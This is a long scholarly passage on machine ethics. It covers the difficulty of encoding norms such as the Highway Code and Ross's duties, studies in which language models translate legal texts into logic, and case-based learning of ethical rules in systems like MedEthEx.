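Under Highway Code changes that took effect in January 2022, traffic should give way to people waiting to cross at a junction, but drivers must give way to people on a zebra crossing. The changes also introduced a hierarchy that places the road users most at risk in a collision at the top. A pedestrian's place at the top does not settle every conflict in the pedestrian's favour, as a simple superiority relation would, because the official explanation adds that everyone still has to behave responsibly.

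*The Highway Code* also says that all road users should be considerate. At the 2023 seminar, Louise Dennis, who formalized the Code with Joe Collenette and Michael Fisher, gave this as an example of a rule that implicitly relies on norms outside the text. A motorist who drives through a puddle and soaks a bus queue is inconsiderate, and an engineer could add a rule about puddles, but that rule would probably not cover the next inconsiderate act. The engineer cannot treat consideration as mere advice either, because driving without reasonable consideration for other road users is an offence in Britain.

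Dennis also pointed out that the Code allows some things that other norms would forbid, such as driving at night with the headlights off in well-lit areas. A faithful encoding would give the car this permission, so even an encoding without gaps or mistakes can lead the car to do something that most people would consider wrong.

### Ethics without a text

An engineer who wants to know what consideration requires has to turn to ethics, where there is often no text to encode. The closest thing to a list of axioms in modern moral philosophy is probably W. D. Ross's list in *The Right and the Good* (1930). It includes duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return favours, distribute goods justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each is binding unless a weightier duty conflicts with it in the particular situation.

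This structure closely resembles defeasible deontic logic, except in the superiority relation. In one of Ross's examples, someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. The duty to help is weightier in this case. If the promise is solemn and the help would only be carrying a stranger's shopping, the duty to keep the promise is weightier. No single ranking of the two duties is right in both situations, so whoever encodes the duties has to divide each into grades of seriousness and rank the grades. Ross did not claim his list of duties was complete, and he thought people can have only "probable opinion" about what to do when duties conflict.

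*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* suggests that designers could give Ross's duties different weights based on their own intuitions, and argues that we should not expect more certainty from machines than from ourselves. That standard is reasonable, but the bottleneck remains because designers must supply judgements about conflicts between duties, including conflicts they have not yet imagined.

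Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, goes further than Ross. Particularists deny that sound moral judgement depends on general principles. Dancy's main argument, set out in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), is that the same fact can count in favour of an action in one situation and not in another. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but if I discover that you stole it from the library, I no longer have that reason. Ross holds that a promise always counts for something, even when another duty outweighs it, whereas Dancy thinks that a consideration can lose its force completely or even count against the action.

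Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that this variation is compatible with principles, because a principle can include the conditions under which a fact counts. For example, borrowing a book could be a reason to return it to the lender unless the lender stole it. A particularist will answer that the new condition needs conditions of its own, since the thief might have confessed and promised to take the book back to the library.

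If no finite list of correct moral principles exists, every set of principles that designers encode will give a wrong answer somewhere, however long they work. But if such a list exists and nobody can write it yet, better methods of collecting moral judgements could bring designers steadily closer to it.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against the stronger claim in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn words like "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be impossible if right actions had no pattern in common. This is a good argument that there is a pattern to learn, but it does not show that anyone could write the pattern down as principles. People recognise faces very reliably, for example, without being able to state how.

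Particularism remains controversial, but the argument that the axioms cannot be finished in advance does not depend on it. A hospital that installs a care robot next spring needs the list of axioms by then, and the weaker claim is enough to show that the list will be incomplete.

### Adding exceptions as they turn up

Defeasible logic helps with this problem because a designer can add exceptions without rewriting the old rules. The designer does not need to foresee the burning engine and can add the priority w4 > w3 after hearing about it. This approach requires accepting that the axioms are never finished and that agents will discover many exceptions by getting them wrong. Such mistakes are tolerable when an agent controls curtains, but much less so when it deals with traffic.

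The seminar's working group described a "trap of update and adjust". A company's machine violates a norm, and the company adds a constraint that makes that violation impossible. The constrained machine then violates a different norm in a new situation. The group warned that after many rounds the machine's behaviour is neither desirable nor predictable, even though predictability was one of the main attractions of explicit axioms.

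Defeasible rules are less vulnerable to this problem than the rigid constraints the group had in mind, because a later rule can override an earlier one. The problem remains, though, since the later rule can still have effects that nobody checked. Someone must also decide whether each proposed exception is correct. Courts have procedures for this, including the use of precedent, but a robot's maintenance team usually has none.

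### Stopping when in doubt

Designers can also cover gaps with a conservative default. The agent might refuse any action that it cannot prove permissible, or stop and call a person, as Bringsjord and colleagues proposed for their hospital robots. This gives the agent a response in every situation, and it is sensible for many machines, such as a robot lawnmower, which does little harm by switching itself off.

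But stopping is not always safe or even lawful. One of the twenty rules about the white line forbids stopping on the carriageway if this obstructs other traffic or if the vehicle is less than three metres from the line. An autonomous car that stops because it cannot classify the situation may therefore break one norm to avoid breaking another. A care robot that freezes beside a fallen patient may be even worse. Designers have to decide which default is conservative in which circumstances, which is itself a normative question with exceptions.

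A default also applies only when the system has no answer. In the park, a robot with the 25-kilogram definition would have a valid proof that the wheelchair must stay outside, so the default would not apply and the robot would not hesitate or call anyone.

### The technical manual objection

Some critics think that top-down design misunderstands ethics. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* calls this the technical manual objection, inspired by the philosopher Julia Annas. On this view, designers treat making ethical decisions as following instructions, like setting up a computer from its manual. A person who consulted a manual before every moral choice would not seem wise, and the manual would help little when its instructions conflicted.

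The paper replies that the objection succeeds only against machines with certain goals. A manual is not enough for a machine meant to exercise moral wisdom in any situation, but it may be enough for one meant to reach the right conclusion reliably in settings where the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial. It does not matter much whether a machine that reminds patients to take their tablets has a virtuous character. People could keep making decisions such as which patient a doctor should treat first.

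The paper also considers a bolder defence, that someone might write an ethical manual, test it on many hypothetical cases, and find that people who follow it do better than practising doctors. The paper is sceptical, and adds that such a result would really show how unreliable doctors are. That response seems too hasty, because a hospital choosing between the manual and unaided judgement would care which leads to better decisions, so the experiment would be worth running.

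Under this defence, top-down agents should stay out of difficult ethical territory, a limit that many machine ethicists would find disappointing, according to the paper. The defence also relies on designers to recognise easy settings in advance. Opening a patient's curtains on request seems like an easy case, but it becomes hard if the patient is undressed and distressed. A machine limited to easy cases must detect when a case has become hard, and its encoded norms cannot help it detect a difficulty that its designers never considered.

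## Translating norm texts into logic with language models

Large language models can read a statute and write formal code, so an obvious response to the bottleneck is to keep the axioms and have a model write them. The agent would still reason from explicit rules that people can inspect. If the model misreads a clause, the mistake ends up in a written rule, where someone may find it before the agent acts on it.

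Researchers tried to automate encoding before language models were good enough for it. Dragoni, Villata, Rizzi and Governatori built a parser that used fixed grammatical patterns to extract rules from legal sentences under human supervision. According to Horner and colleagues, it gave reasonable results but needed many attempts, depended heavily on the format of the text, and did not greatly reduce the time needed for a complete encoding.

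### From a clause to a set of rules

Horner and colleagues gave language models the same Australian clauses on complaint handling that the parser had processed. One model, DeepSeek-R1, first splits the text into short pieces, because a single article can run to five pages and a model may overlook details in a long passage. For each piece, they then prompt a model to define the atoms, set out the if-then structure, decide what is obligatory, permitted or prohibited, and write the rules. The prompt includes three worked examples and an instruction to use simple atoms, such as complaint(X) and urgent(X) instead of urgentComplaint(X).

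Three of the eight models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, answer directly. The other five, o1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Even with settings meant to make the output repeatable, the same prompt did not always produce the same rules.

The last step is checking, for which Horner and colleagues use six questions:

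1. Does the encoding cover everything in the clause?
2. Is each rule well formed and not redundant?
3. Does the rule mean something that the clause supports?
4. Are the obligations, permissions, prohibitions and negations in the right places?
5. Does the rule have the right conditions, with none missing or superfluous?
6. Do the atoms have meaningful names, and does the encoding reuse them where it should?

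The first question is about the whole clause, and the other five are about each rule. A rule that fails one question counts as failing all the later ones, and its score is the fraction of the five that it passes. The clause's score is the average of its rules' scores, halved if the encoding is incomplete.

### Two encodings of one clause

Horner and colleagues regard the following as a complete encoding of the clause on closing complaints, which requires either the consumer's consent or compliance with clause (c), (d) or (e):

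    k1: complaint(X) ⇒[O] ¬closeComplaint(X)
    k2: complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒[P] closeComplaint(X)
    k3: complaint(X), complied8.2.1.c(X) ⇒[P] closeComplaint(X)
    k4: complaint(X), complied8.2.1.d(X) ⇒[P] closeComplaint(X)
    k5: complaint(X), complied8.2.1.e(X) ⇒[P] closeComplaint(X)

Without k1, the encoding would never forbid anything, and would score 0.5 even if the other rules were perfect. An early version of the prompt produced k2 with an obligation instead of a permission, so a supplier would have had to close every complaint once the consumer consented. That rule fails the fourth question and scores 0.4.

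One of the models produced a subtler fault:

    m1: consentConsumer(X) ⇒[P] closeComplaint(X)
    m2: compliedWithClauseC(X) ⇒[P] closeComplaint(X)
    m3: compliedWithClauseD(X) ⇒[P] closeComplaint(X)
    m4: compliedWithClauseE(X) ⇒[P] closeComplaint(X)
    m5: ¬consentConsumer(X), ¬compliedWithClauseC(X),
        ¬compliedWithClauseD(X), ¬compliedWithClauseE(X)
        ⇒[O] ¬closeComplaint(X)

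It is unclear which clause (c) the name compliedWithClauseC refers to. Horner and colleagues also object that m5 has too many conditions. They think complaint(X) would be enough, since m1 already implies that consent overrides the ban.

But this is true only if somebody ranks the permission above the ban. Horner and colleagues left rankings out of the task because few occurred in their data. Without a ranking, k1 and k2 block each other when the consumer consents, like the two unranked park rules, and closing the complaint is only weakly permitted. The "good" encoding therefore needs four more lines, from k2 > k1 to k5 > k1. The faulty one works without them, but the ban applies only once the agent has established that all four exceptions fail.

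### How the 2025 models compared with the parser

Horner and colleagues also compared the models' rules with the expert encoding of 22 pieces of the code. A generated rule fully matches an expert rule if its conditions and conclusion both have the same meaning as the expert's. Precision is the share of generated rules that match, and recall is the share of expert rules that the translator reproduces.

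| Translator | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier parser | 24 | 58.54% | 66.67% |
| GPT-4o, one piece at a time | 32 | 68.09% | 61.54% |
| o3, one piece at a time | 36 | 63.16% | 69.23% |
| GPT-4o, all pieces in one prompt | 29 | 80.56% | 55.77% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 36 | 80.00% | 69.23% |

The best precision, 80.56%, and the best recall, 69.23%, came from different set-ups. Horner and colleagues attribute the best precision to a fine-tuned model in their text, but to the ordinary GPT-4o in their results table. The fine-tuned version, trained further on 44 pieces from other sections of the code, came close to both figures. More than one round of training made it worse.

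Horner and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable with the parser's, because the two teams counted the expert rules differently. If the parser's 24 matches were scored against 52 rules instead of 36, its recall would be 46%, though a recount might also change the number of matches. Horner and colleagues claim only that the models perform similarly to the parser.

Because each expert rule can match only one generated rule, a model loses precision even when it correctly splits one rule into two. For one piece of the code, the experts wrote three rules and the models typically wrote six. On the other hand, Horner and colleagues improved the prompt after seeing errors in the clause on closing complaints, which is also among the 22 pieces used for scoring. The final prompt may therefore do worse on a code they did not tune it for.

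The models were most reliable at marking the deontic mode. In the comparison with the expert encoding, they correctly labelled every atom they produced, whereas the parser had correctly labelled 47 of 49.

### Why naming atoms causes most of the errors

Horner and colleagues also divided the work between two models. The first extracted atoms with a short description of each, and the second used them to write rules. This did worse than the best single prompt. Changing the second model barely changed the scores, so the researchers concluded that most errors came from the first stage. This makes sense because the second model can only build rules from the atoms it receives. If the first has fused two conditions into one atom or left one out, a better rule-writer cannot easily correct the error.

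Atoms also have to be used consistently across the whole code. Most models named the same condition differently from one piece to the next, as human coders do when they don't coordinate. They also wrote sensible atoms for compliance with clause (c) but didn't use them when encoding that clause, so the exception in the clause on closing complaints had no effect. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini produced 93 and 96 atoms, compared with 69 in the expert encoding.

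Giving the models more context did not solve this problem. When Horner and colleagues supplied a list of earlier atoms, the models reused more of them, but often where they did not belong. Supplying all 22 pieces at once raised reuse slightly, but the models merged facts that needed separate rules, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote only 31 rules instead of 47.

Horner and colleagues suggest giving a model only the most relevant earlier atoms, or adding a step that merges similar ones. A simpler remedy is for people to define the vocabulary beforehand. The traffic studies below do this, so their results do not show that a model can translate norms without a predefined vocabulary.

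### Translating traffic rules

Researchers began translating traffic rules into logic early because an autonomous car needs them in a form it can check. Zin and colleagues trace this work back to encodings written by hand. Maierhofer and colleagues (2020) encoded German motorway rules in metric temporal logic, which can express that something must hold until an event occurs or within a number of seconds. Manas and Paschke (2023) used a language tool to identify who does what in a rule, then mapped the rule to temporal logic. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) uses a language model that reasons step by step to translate the rules, and people review its formulas. Zin and colleagues report that it achieved strong accuracy on a selected set of rules.

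Zin and colleagues wanted to remove the human from this process. They had GPT-4.1 translate the twenty court-made rules on the solid white line into Prolog, with a list of sixty ready-made atoms taken from earlier manual encodings. In the simplest version, the model saw nineteen worked examples and then translated a rule directly. A second version did the same with rules that had first been rewritten in a restricted form of English. The third used no examples but took the model through four stages:

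1. Identify the agent, action, conditions, exceptions and deontic mode, along with any unstated facts.
2. Describe the driving scene in ordinary language.
3. Turn the result into Prolog and explain the translation briefly.
4. Set everything out in a standard format.

For the rule against using the oncoming lane to overtake, the second stage produces a description of two opposing lanes, a slower vehicle ahead and a driver who would have to cross the line to pass it. The resulting Prolog rule forbids only overtaking that uses the oncoming lane.

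The staged prompt got 15 of the 20 rules right, compared with 12 for direct translation and 11 for restricted English. The result is promising but small. The staged prompt got four rules right that direct translation got wrong, and the reverse was true for one, so its lead over direct translation could easily be due to chance.

All three methods failed on the same three rules, none of which simply bans a manoeuvre: the rule on overtaking in a narrow lane, the general ban on overtaking, and the rule on what a pedestrian may trust drivers to do.

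A translation can also be judged correct but be of little use to a car. Where a rule calls for a safe distance, the model tended to write an atom such as safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle) without specifying the distance in metres. Zin and colleagues consider this faithful to the text but acknowledge that it limits how an operational system can use the code. Similarly, the assessors accepted two translations of a rule that permits crossing the line "in exceptional cases" without defining those cases.

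Other problems came from the target language. Prolog has no built-in operators for time, so GPT-4.1 tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban. Its translations captured many exceptions introduced by "unless" but did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules prevails.

### What newer models have made easier

Language models have improved considerably since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The later studies below show where translation has become easier, but they use different texts, so we can't tell from them how today's models would score on the telecommunications code or the white-line rules.

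The clearest progress is on tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, with one small function for each cell of a form. They ran the programs on accountant-prepared returns that the models had not seen. GPT-6's programs, written in a single pass, got 95% of the 2025 returns and all of the 2024 returns entirely right. Those from GPT-5.5 at a medium setting got 17.5% and 29.4% right, and those from Claude Opus 5.5 got 52.5% and 92.2%.

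Han and colleagues also compared 50 randomly chosen cells from Opus's program with a version written by people. For 43 of them, a coding agent proved that the two versions always give the same answer. Opus made mistakes in six of the other seven. In the last one, the human version was wrong because it gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

Tax forms are among the easiest norm texts to translate. Han and colleagues chose them because officials have already turned the law into instructions for ordinary taxpayers, which leaves little to interpret. The forms also come with worked returns, and the full system uses their known answers to find and repair faulty cells. A code on complaint handling does not come with worked cases that could be used this way.

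*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check translations without a reference translation. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the result back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver tests whether the first and last formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a model looks for the step that went wrong and repairs it.

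They applied this to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code. They drafted a vocabulary by hand, extended it with a model and then edited it, ending with nearly 200 atoms. With Claude Opus 4.6, 67 rules passed the test at first and 128 passed after repair. One author then judged 25 of Claude's encodings without knowing which had passed. Some of these came from a second set of rules, on hunting and fishing. The author found 21 faithful and four with a minor fault, such as a wrong bound.

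That is encouraging, though it is one person's judgement of a small sample. Eight of the eleven encodings that failed the test were faithful, so an expert who reviewed only the failures would spend much of the time on false alarms. One of the fourteen that passed had a fault, and Amrollahi and colleagues point out that the test cannot detect a condition that the model drops in both directions. The rules that repair did not fix involved missing vocabulary, nested conditions, exceptions, and numerical limits that depend on something else. The system also encodes each rule in isolation, so it cannot rank one against another.

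Translation therefore relieves part of the bottleneck, since a model can draft rules in minutes and mark obligations and permissions consistently. It is less clear how much labour this saves, because Horner and colleagues did not time anyone correcting the drafts. Encoding the articles accounts for only about a sixth of the hours estimated for the Italian Criminal Code, so most of the work would remain even if drafting took no time, unless models could also be trusted with the testing.

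### Nine models and ten provisions

Translating a norm faster still requires choosing one reading of it. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine frontier models each encode ten provisions of EU law as decision trees. A solver then searched pairs of trees for every combination of facts on which they gave different answers, and a model wrote up selected combinations as short cases for a lawyer to read. This is close to the experiment missing from the studies of human coders, because it compares the encodings' answers as well as their form.

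Encodings with nearly the same structure still gave different answers on many cases. For example, the models split evenly on whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists prohibited uses of AI, bans a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators disagree about this too. A better model would not necessarily remove such a split, since the text may support both readings.

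The choice of reading can have large consequences. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) mentions work on Italian electoral law in which competing readings, applied to the 2022 results, elect different deputies, and one of the readings reproduces the official outcome. A robot's designers usually have no comparable record to check their reading against.

Vernie and Grabmair's method greatly reduces the work of finding disagreements and presents them as concrete situations that a lawyer can judge without reading formulas. But it relies on a model to match the parts of two trees that express the same concept, and Vernie and Grabmair could not measure how often the matches are right. Someone with the authority to choose a reading must still settle each disagreement.

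### Errors that look correct

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes a scenario, rules and facts for an article of the EU's data protection law, and four others score the result. Human reviewers then examined 120 of the 400 examples that had passed. The agents did well when a right depended on a list of explicit conditions, as with the right to take one's data to another service. They did badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and breaches that consist of failing to act.

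In one example, a manufacturer hires a health provider to examine its machine operators. An exception for occupational medicine allows the provider to process their medical data. The manufacturer's personnel department then asks for the underlying records, including anxiety scores and medication. The agents' encoding treats the whole health programme as a single processor of data, so the provider's exception also covers the employer, and the reasoner concludes that the personnel department may keep the records. This conclusion is legally wrong, although it follows from the encoded rules. Nguyen and colleagues trace the error to the choice of what the rule is about, and consider automated checks unreliable at finding such errors.

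People also miss mistakes in the generated code. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small trial with four statements. In three cases a person accepted the model's code as correct, and the mistake came to light only when the paper was being written. One program measured the distance to a satellite along the ground and ignored its altitude. According to the paper, a draft that an expert can read is still a real gain over a blank page. That seems right, provided the expert reads it as carefully as they would have written it, which is hard to do when most drafts are good.

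Some norms have never been written down, so there is no text to translate. A household may have firm views about when a care robot should enter a bedroom or repeat what it has overheard. A designer could ask a language model to write plausible rules for such a home, but an expert would have no source to check them against. The people who live there might be unable to state a general rule, though they could probably say what the robot should have done in a particular case.

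## Deriving general principles from judged cases and observed conduct

Some researchers collect judged cases, which describe particular situations and give a verdict on the right thing to do in each, and have a program search for a rule that reproduces the verdicts. The agent would still reason from an explicit rule, but nobody would have to write it. Other researchers use no verdicts and have the agent learn norms from what people do and say.

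### Rawls's procedure

Moral philosophy has a model for deriving principles from verdicts. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests, and whether rational inquiry can show that it is reasonable. His answer begins with competent judges, people of ordinary intelligence and knowledge who look for reasons on both sides, know their own prejudices and can imagine other people's interests. Rawls did not require them to hold any particular moral principle, because that would have assumed what the procedure was supposed to find.

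Only a competent judge's considered judgements count. A considered judgement is one that the judge makes after looking into the facts, feels sure of, and has nothing to gain or fear from. Other competent judges must tend to agree with it, and the judge must not have reached it by consciously applying a principle. If she condemned a lie only because she had a rule against lying, inferring that rule from her verdict would not show whether the rule was correct.

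The next step is to look for principles that account for these judgements. Someone who applied the principles strictly, setting their own intuitions aside, should reach the same verdict as the judges in each case. Rawls admitted that such principles might not exist and that there was no mechanical method for finding them. He also wanted the principles to help with cases on which people disagree, and thought a judge whose verdict conflicts with them should sometimes be willing to give it up.

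John Rawls developed the idea of reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person moves back and forth between principles and judgements about cases, revising whichever seems less secure, until the two agree. For example, a doctor might find that a principle fits all her verdicts except one, and then realise that she had disliked the patient in that case, which gives her a reason to revise the verdict rather than the principle.

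### Scoring a refusal of treatment

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, turned part of this procedure into a program called MedEthEx. They had first programmed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which adds up the pleasure and displeasure each action would cause. Most ethicists reject that theory because it can permit killing one person to save several. The researchers preferred a list of duties like Ross's. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, so they wanted a program to learn how to resolve them from experts' verdicts.

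MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A healthcare worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score on three duties:

- Avoiding harm runs from −2 (the option will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented) to +2 (it will probably prevent severe harm).
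- Doing good runs from −2 (the other option would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly) to +2 (this option probably will).
- Respecting autonomy is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a decision that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is.

A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

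In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The antibiotic would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him.

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Difference | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The verdict is that the worker should accept the refusal, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. MedEthEx learned from this case and three others. For each case, the table gives the preferred option's scores minus the other option's.

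| Case | Verdict | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic: the patient refuses on religious grounds. | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Virus: the patient believes a false rumour and refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms. | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Cancer: the patient has convinced himself that he is healthy and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
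| Facial growth: the patient, whom the doctor believes to be depressed, refuses safe surgery that could transform his life. | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

### The rule that MedEthEx learned

The program uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) gives the general definition. The programmer supplies background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, and the learner searches for a set of rules H such that B and H together entail the positive examples but not the negative ones.

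MedEthEx learns when one action supersedes another, meaning that it is ethically preferable. Each judged case is a positive example, and swapping its two options produces a negative one, so the four cases yield eight examples. The learner starts from the assumption that every action supersedes every other, and narrows this down until it has excluded all the negative examples. It ended with four clauses, and an action supersedes the alternative if its differences satisfy any of them:

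    c1: autonomy ≥ 3
    c2: avoiding harm ≥ −1, doing good ≥ −3, autonomy ≥ −1
    c3: avoiding harm ≥ 1, autonomy ≥ −2
    c4: doing good ≥ 3, autonomy ≥ −2

In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal has an autonomy difference of +3, so it satisfies c1. Trying again has a difference of −3, which is too low to satisfy any clause. The program therefore recommends accepting.

In plain English, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause avoidable harm or cost the patient a major improvement in quality of life. Otherwise the worker should accept the decision. An engineer could write this in defeasible deontic logic with three rules:

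    d1: Refusal ⇒[O] ¬TryAgain
    d2: Refusal, NotFullyAutonomous, AvoidableHarm ⇒[O] TryAgain
    d3: Refusal, NotFullyAutonomous, MajorBenefitLost ⇒[O] TryAgain

The rankings are d2 > d1 and d3 > d1. Ross's list lacked such rankings, and the learner derived them from verdicts, so nobody had to rank duties in the abstract. The Andersons have said that, to their knowledge, nobody had stated this principle before.

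A simpler learner that gave each duty a positive weight and chose the option with the higher total could not reproduce all four of these cases. If the weights are H for avoiding harm, G for doing good and A for autonomy, the antibiotic case requires 3A > 4H + 4G, because autonomy prevails over both other duties. The cancer case requires 2H + 2G > 2A, which doubles to 4H + 4G > 4A. Together they imply 3A > 4A, which is impossible if A is positive. Anderson and colleagues also reject weights as not expressive enough, although Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as computing a weighted sum.

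### Two cases that the examples do not settle

There are 18 possible versions of the dilemma, because the harm and the benefit at stake each have three levels and autonomy has two. Anderson and colleagues report that the rule learned from four of them also covers the other 14 correctly. If the decision is fully autonomous, the rule always recommends accepting it. Its answers for the remaining nine versions are:

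| Not fully autonomous | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Major benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept (virus) | Try again (facial growth) |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again (cancer) | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Four examples were enough to get 14 new cases right, but most of those cases require very little learning. If the worker should respect a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will probably die, the same surely holds when less is at stake. The antibiotic case alone therefore settles the other eight versions with a fully autonomous decision. Similar reasoning from the other three examples settles four more.

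In the remaining two versions, the refusal leads to some or severe harm, but the patient loses no benefit. For example, a patient with a dirty wound might refuse a tetanus injection because of a false rumour. The injection might prevent severe harm, but it would not make his life better than it is now. The learned rule recommends trying again. A rival rule, under which harm justifies trying again only if the patient also loses some benefit, fits all four training cases equally well but recommends accepting the refusal.

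Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of dividing the cases would also work and explain that their learner is biased toward clauses that constrain as few duties as possible. This bias is a convenient default for a programmer, but here it determines whether a doctor speaks to the patient again. It happens to give the answer most people would probably want.

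With only 18 versions, an ethicist can judge the two open cases, and Anderson and colleagues intend their rule to change whenever a new case contradicts it. But three duties allow 729 combinations of differences on a five-point scale, and Ross's seven duties would allow almost 4.8 million. Most would never occur, but the rest would still be too many for anyone to judge. A program could instead pick out cases on which rival rules disagree, much as Vernie and Grabmair's solver did for competing encodings of EU law. This makes good use of an ethicist's time, though it can only compare rules already among the learner's candidates. Another option is to leave the gap open until someone decides a real case there, as in John Horty's reason model of precedent.

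### Where the duties and scores come from

Anderson and colleagues took the three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*; the learner did not discover them. The book also includes justice, which is not at issue in this dilemma. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more often there than in other fields, and they say that the system can learn only where experts agree. Disagreement among experts was the part of the bottleneck that faster encoding could not remove, and MedEthEx avoids it by using cases on which they agree.

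The verdicts come from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock on making medical decisions for other people, and from the team's own ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, reflect a general consensus. These verdicts probably do not meet Rawls's condition that the judge should not have applied a principle. Philosophers who wrote a book on medical decisions may well have had a principle in mind, and if so, the program partly recovered what they already believed.

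The scores are even more delicate. In the cancer case, the patient's refusal counts as causing some harm, because he will die sooner, and as losing some benefit, because he will miss a somewhat longer life. This appears to be the same loss scored twice. Recording it only as a lost benefit would give the case the same scores as the virus case, for which the rule recommends accepting the refusal. The doctor would then let the patient die sooner because the patient wrongly thinks he is healthy. The learned rule cannot correct this error, since the scores are its only input.

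MedEthEx asks the healthcare worker questions and converts the answers into scores. Anderson and colleagues built this interface from ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma, so people still had to write some of the system's moral knowledge by hand. A user also has to describe every new case in the interface's terms.

The Andersons also reused the learned rule in EthEl, a program that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and EthEl raises the scores as time passes. It applies the rule to these scores to decide when to remind the patient again or, if she keeps refusing, notify the doctor. The designers treat notifying the doctor as equivalent to trying again in the original dilemma, but many patients would mind being reported to their doctor much more than having another conversation. A rule that is correct for the cases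 it was learned from can still fail in a new setting if the original scale doesn't capture a difference like this.

### Learning in other domains

If two cases have identical scores but ethicists give them opposite verdicts, no rule based on those scores can fit both, and a duty may be missing. The ethicists can then add a duty or use a finer scale to distinguish the cases. They could also withdraw one of the verdicts, which would be closer to Rawls's idea than adjusting the rule to fit every verdict.

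*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method from one medical dilemma to any domain. The system conducts a dialogue with ethicists and uses inductive logic programming to turn their verdicts into a principle. According to the project's website, Machine Ethics, the first step is to determine the relevant features and duties from cases with a consensus verdict, so the designers no longer have to list the duties in advance.

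Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the system's judgements with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. How good this result is depends on how often ethicists agree with each other on the same questions. If they nearly always agree, 17 disagreements are a lot for a robot that acts without consulting anyone.

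Dyoub and colleagues apply inductive logic programming to customer-service chatbots. A company's code of conduct may require honesty and empathy, but it rarely explains what these mean in a given conversation. A trainer supplies the facts of particular exchanges and judges whether each was ethical. A learning program called ILED then generates the missing rules, which the system adds to its knowledge base using answer set programming.

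For example, suppose the trainer objects whenever the chatbot claims a benefit that nothing in the product information supports. The learner might propose this rule:

    unethical(X) ← answer(X), claimsBenefit(X), not supported(X)

If the trainer then accepts an answer that jokingly calls a coffee machine the best in the universe, the learner needs an exception for obvious jokes, which it can add if the vocabulary contains an atom for jokes. In inductive logic programming, the programmer usually specifies in advance which atoms a learned rule may contain, because otherwise the learner would have far too many rules to search. Learning from cases still requires choosing atoms, the task that caused most of the errors when language models translated legal texts.

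In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub and colleagues recommend their approach partly because inductive logic programming can generalize from a few examples, and judged cases in ethics are scarce. The paper gives no figures for the accuracy of the learned rules, so it is better evidence for the design than for how well it performs.

### Whether anyone can justify a learned rule

One objection to learning is that it gives up the advantages of explicit axioms. A learned rule generalizes from a sample and could be wrong about the next case. If the agent uses a neural network, its decisions may also be impossible to explain. Marcello Guarini trained a small network on cases of killing and letting die, and it gave plausible verdicts on new cases, but he concluded in 2006 that an agent also needs explicit principles because it must be able to question and revise its initial verdicts.

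Dyoub and colleagues reply that inductive logic programming produces rules that people can read. They cite an experiment by Stephen Muggleton and others (2018) in which participants failed to learn a concept from the data on their own but could apply it correctly once they had the rule the program had learned. A hospital could print MedEthEx's principle on a card and discuss it with its staff.

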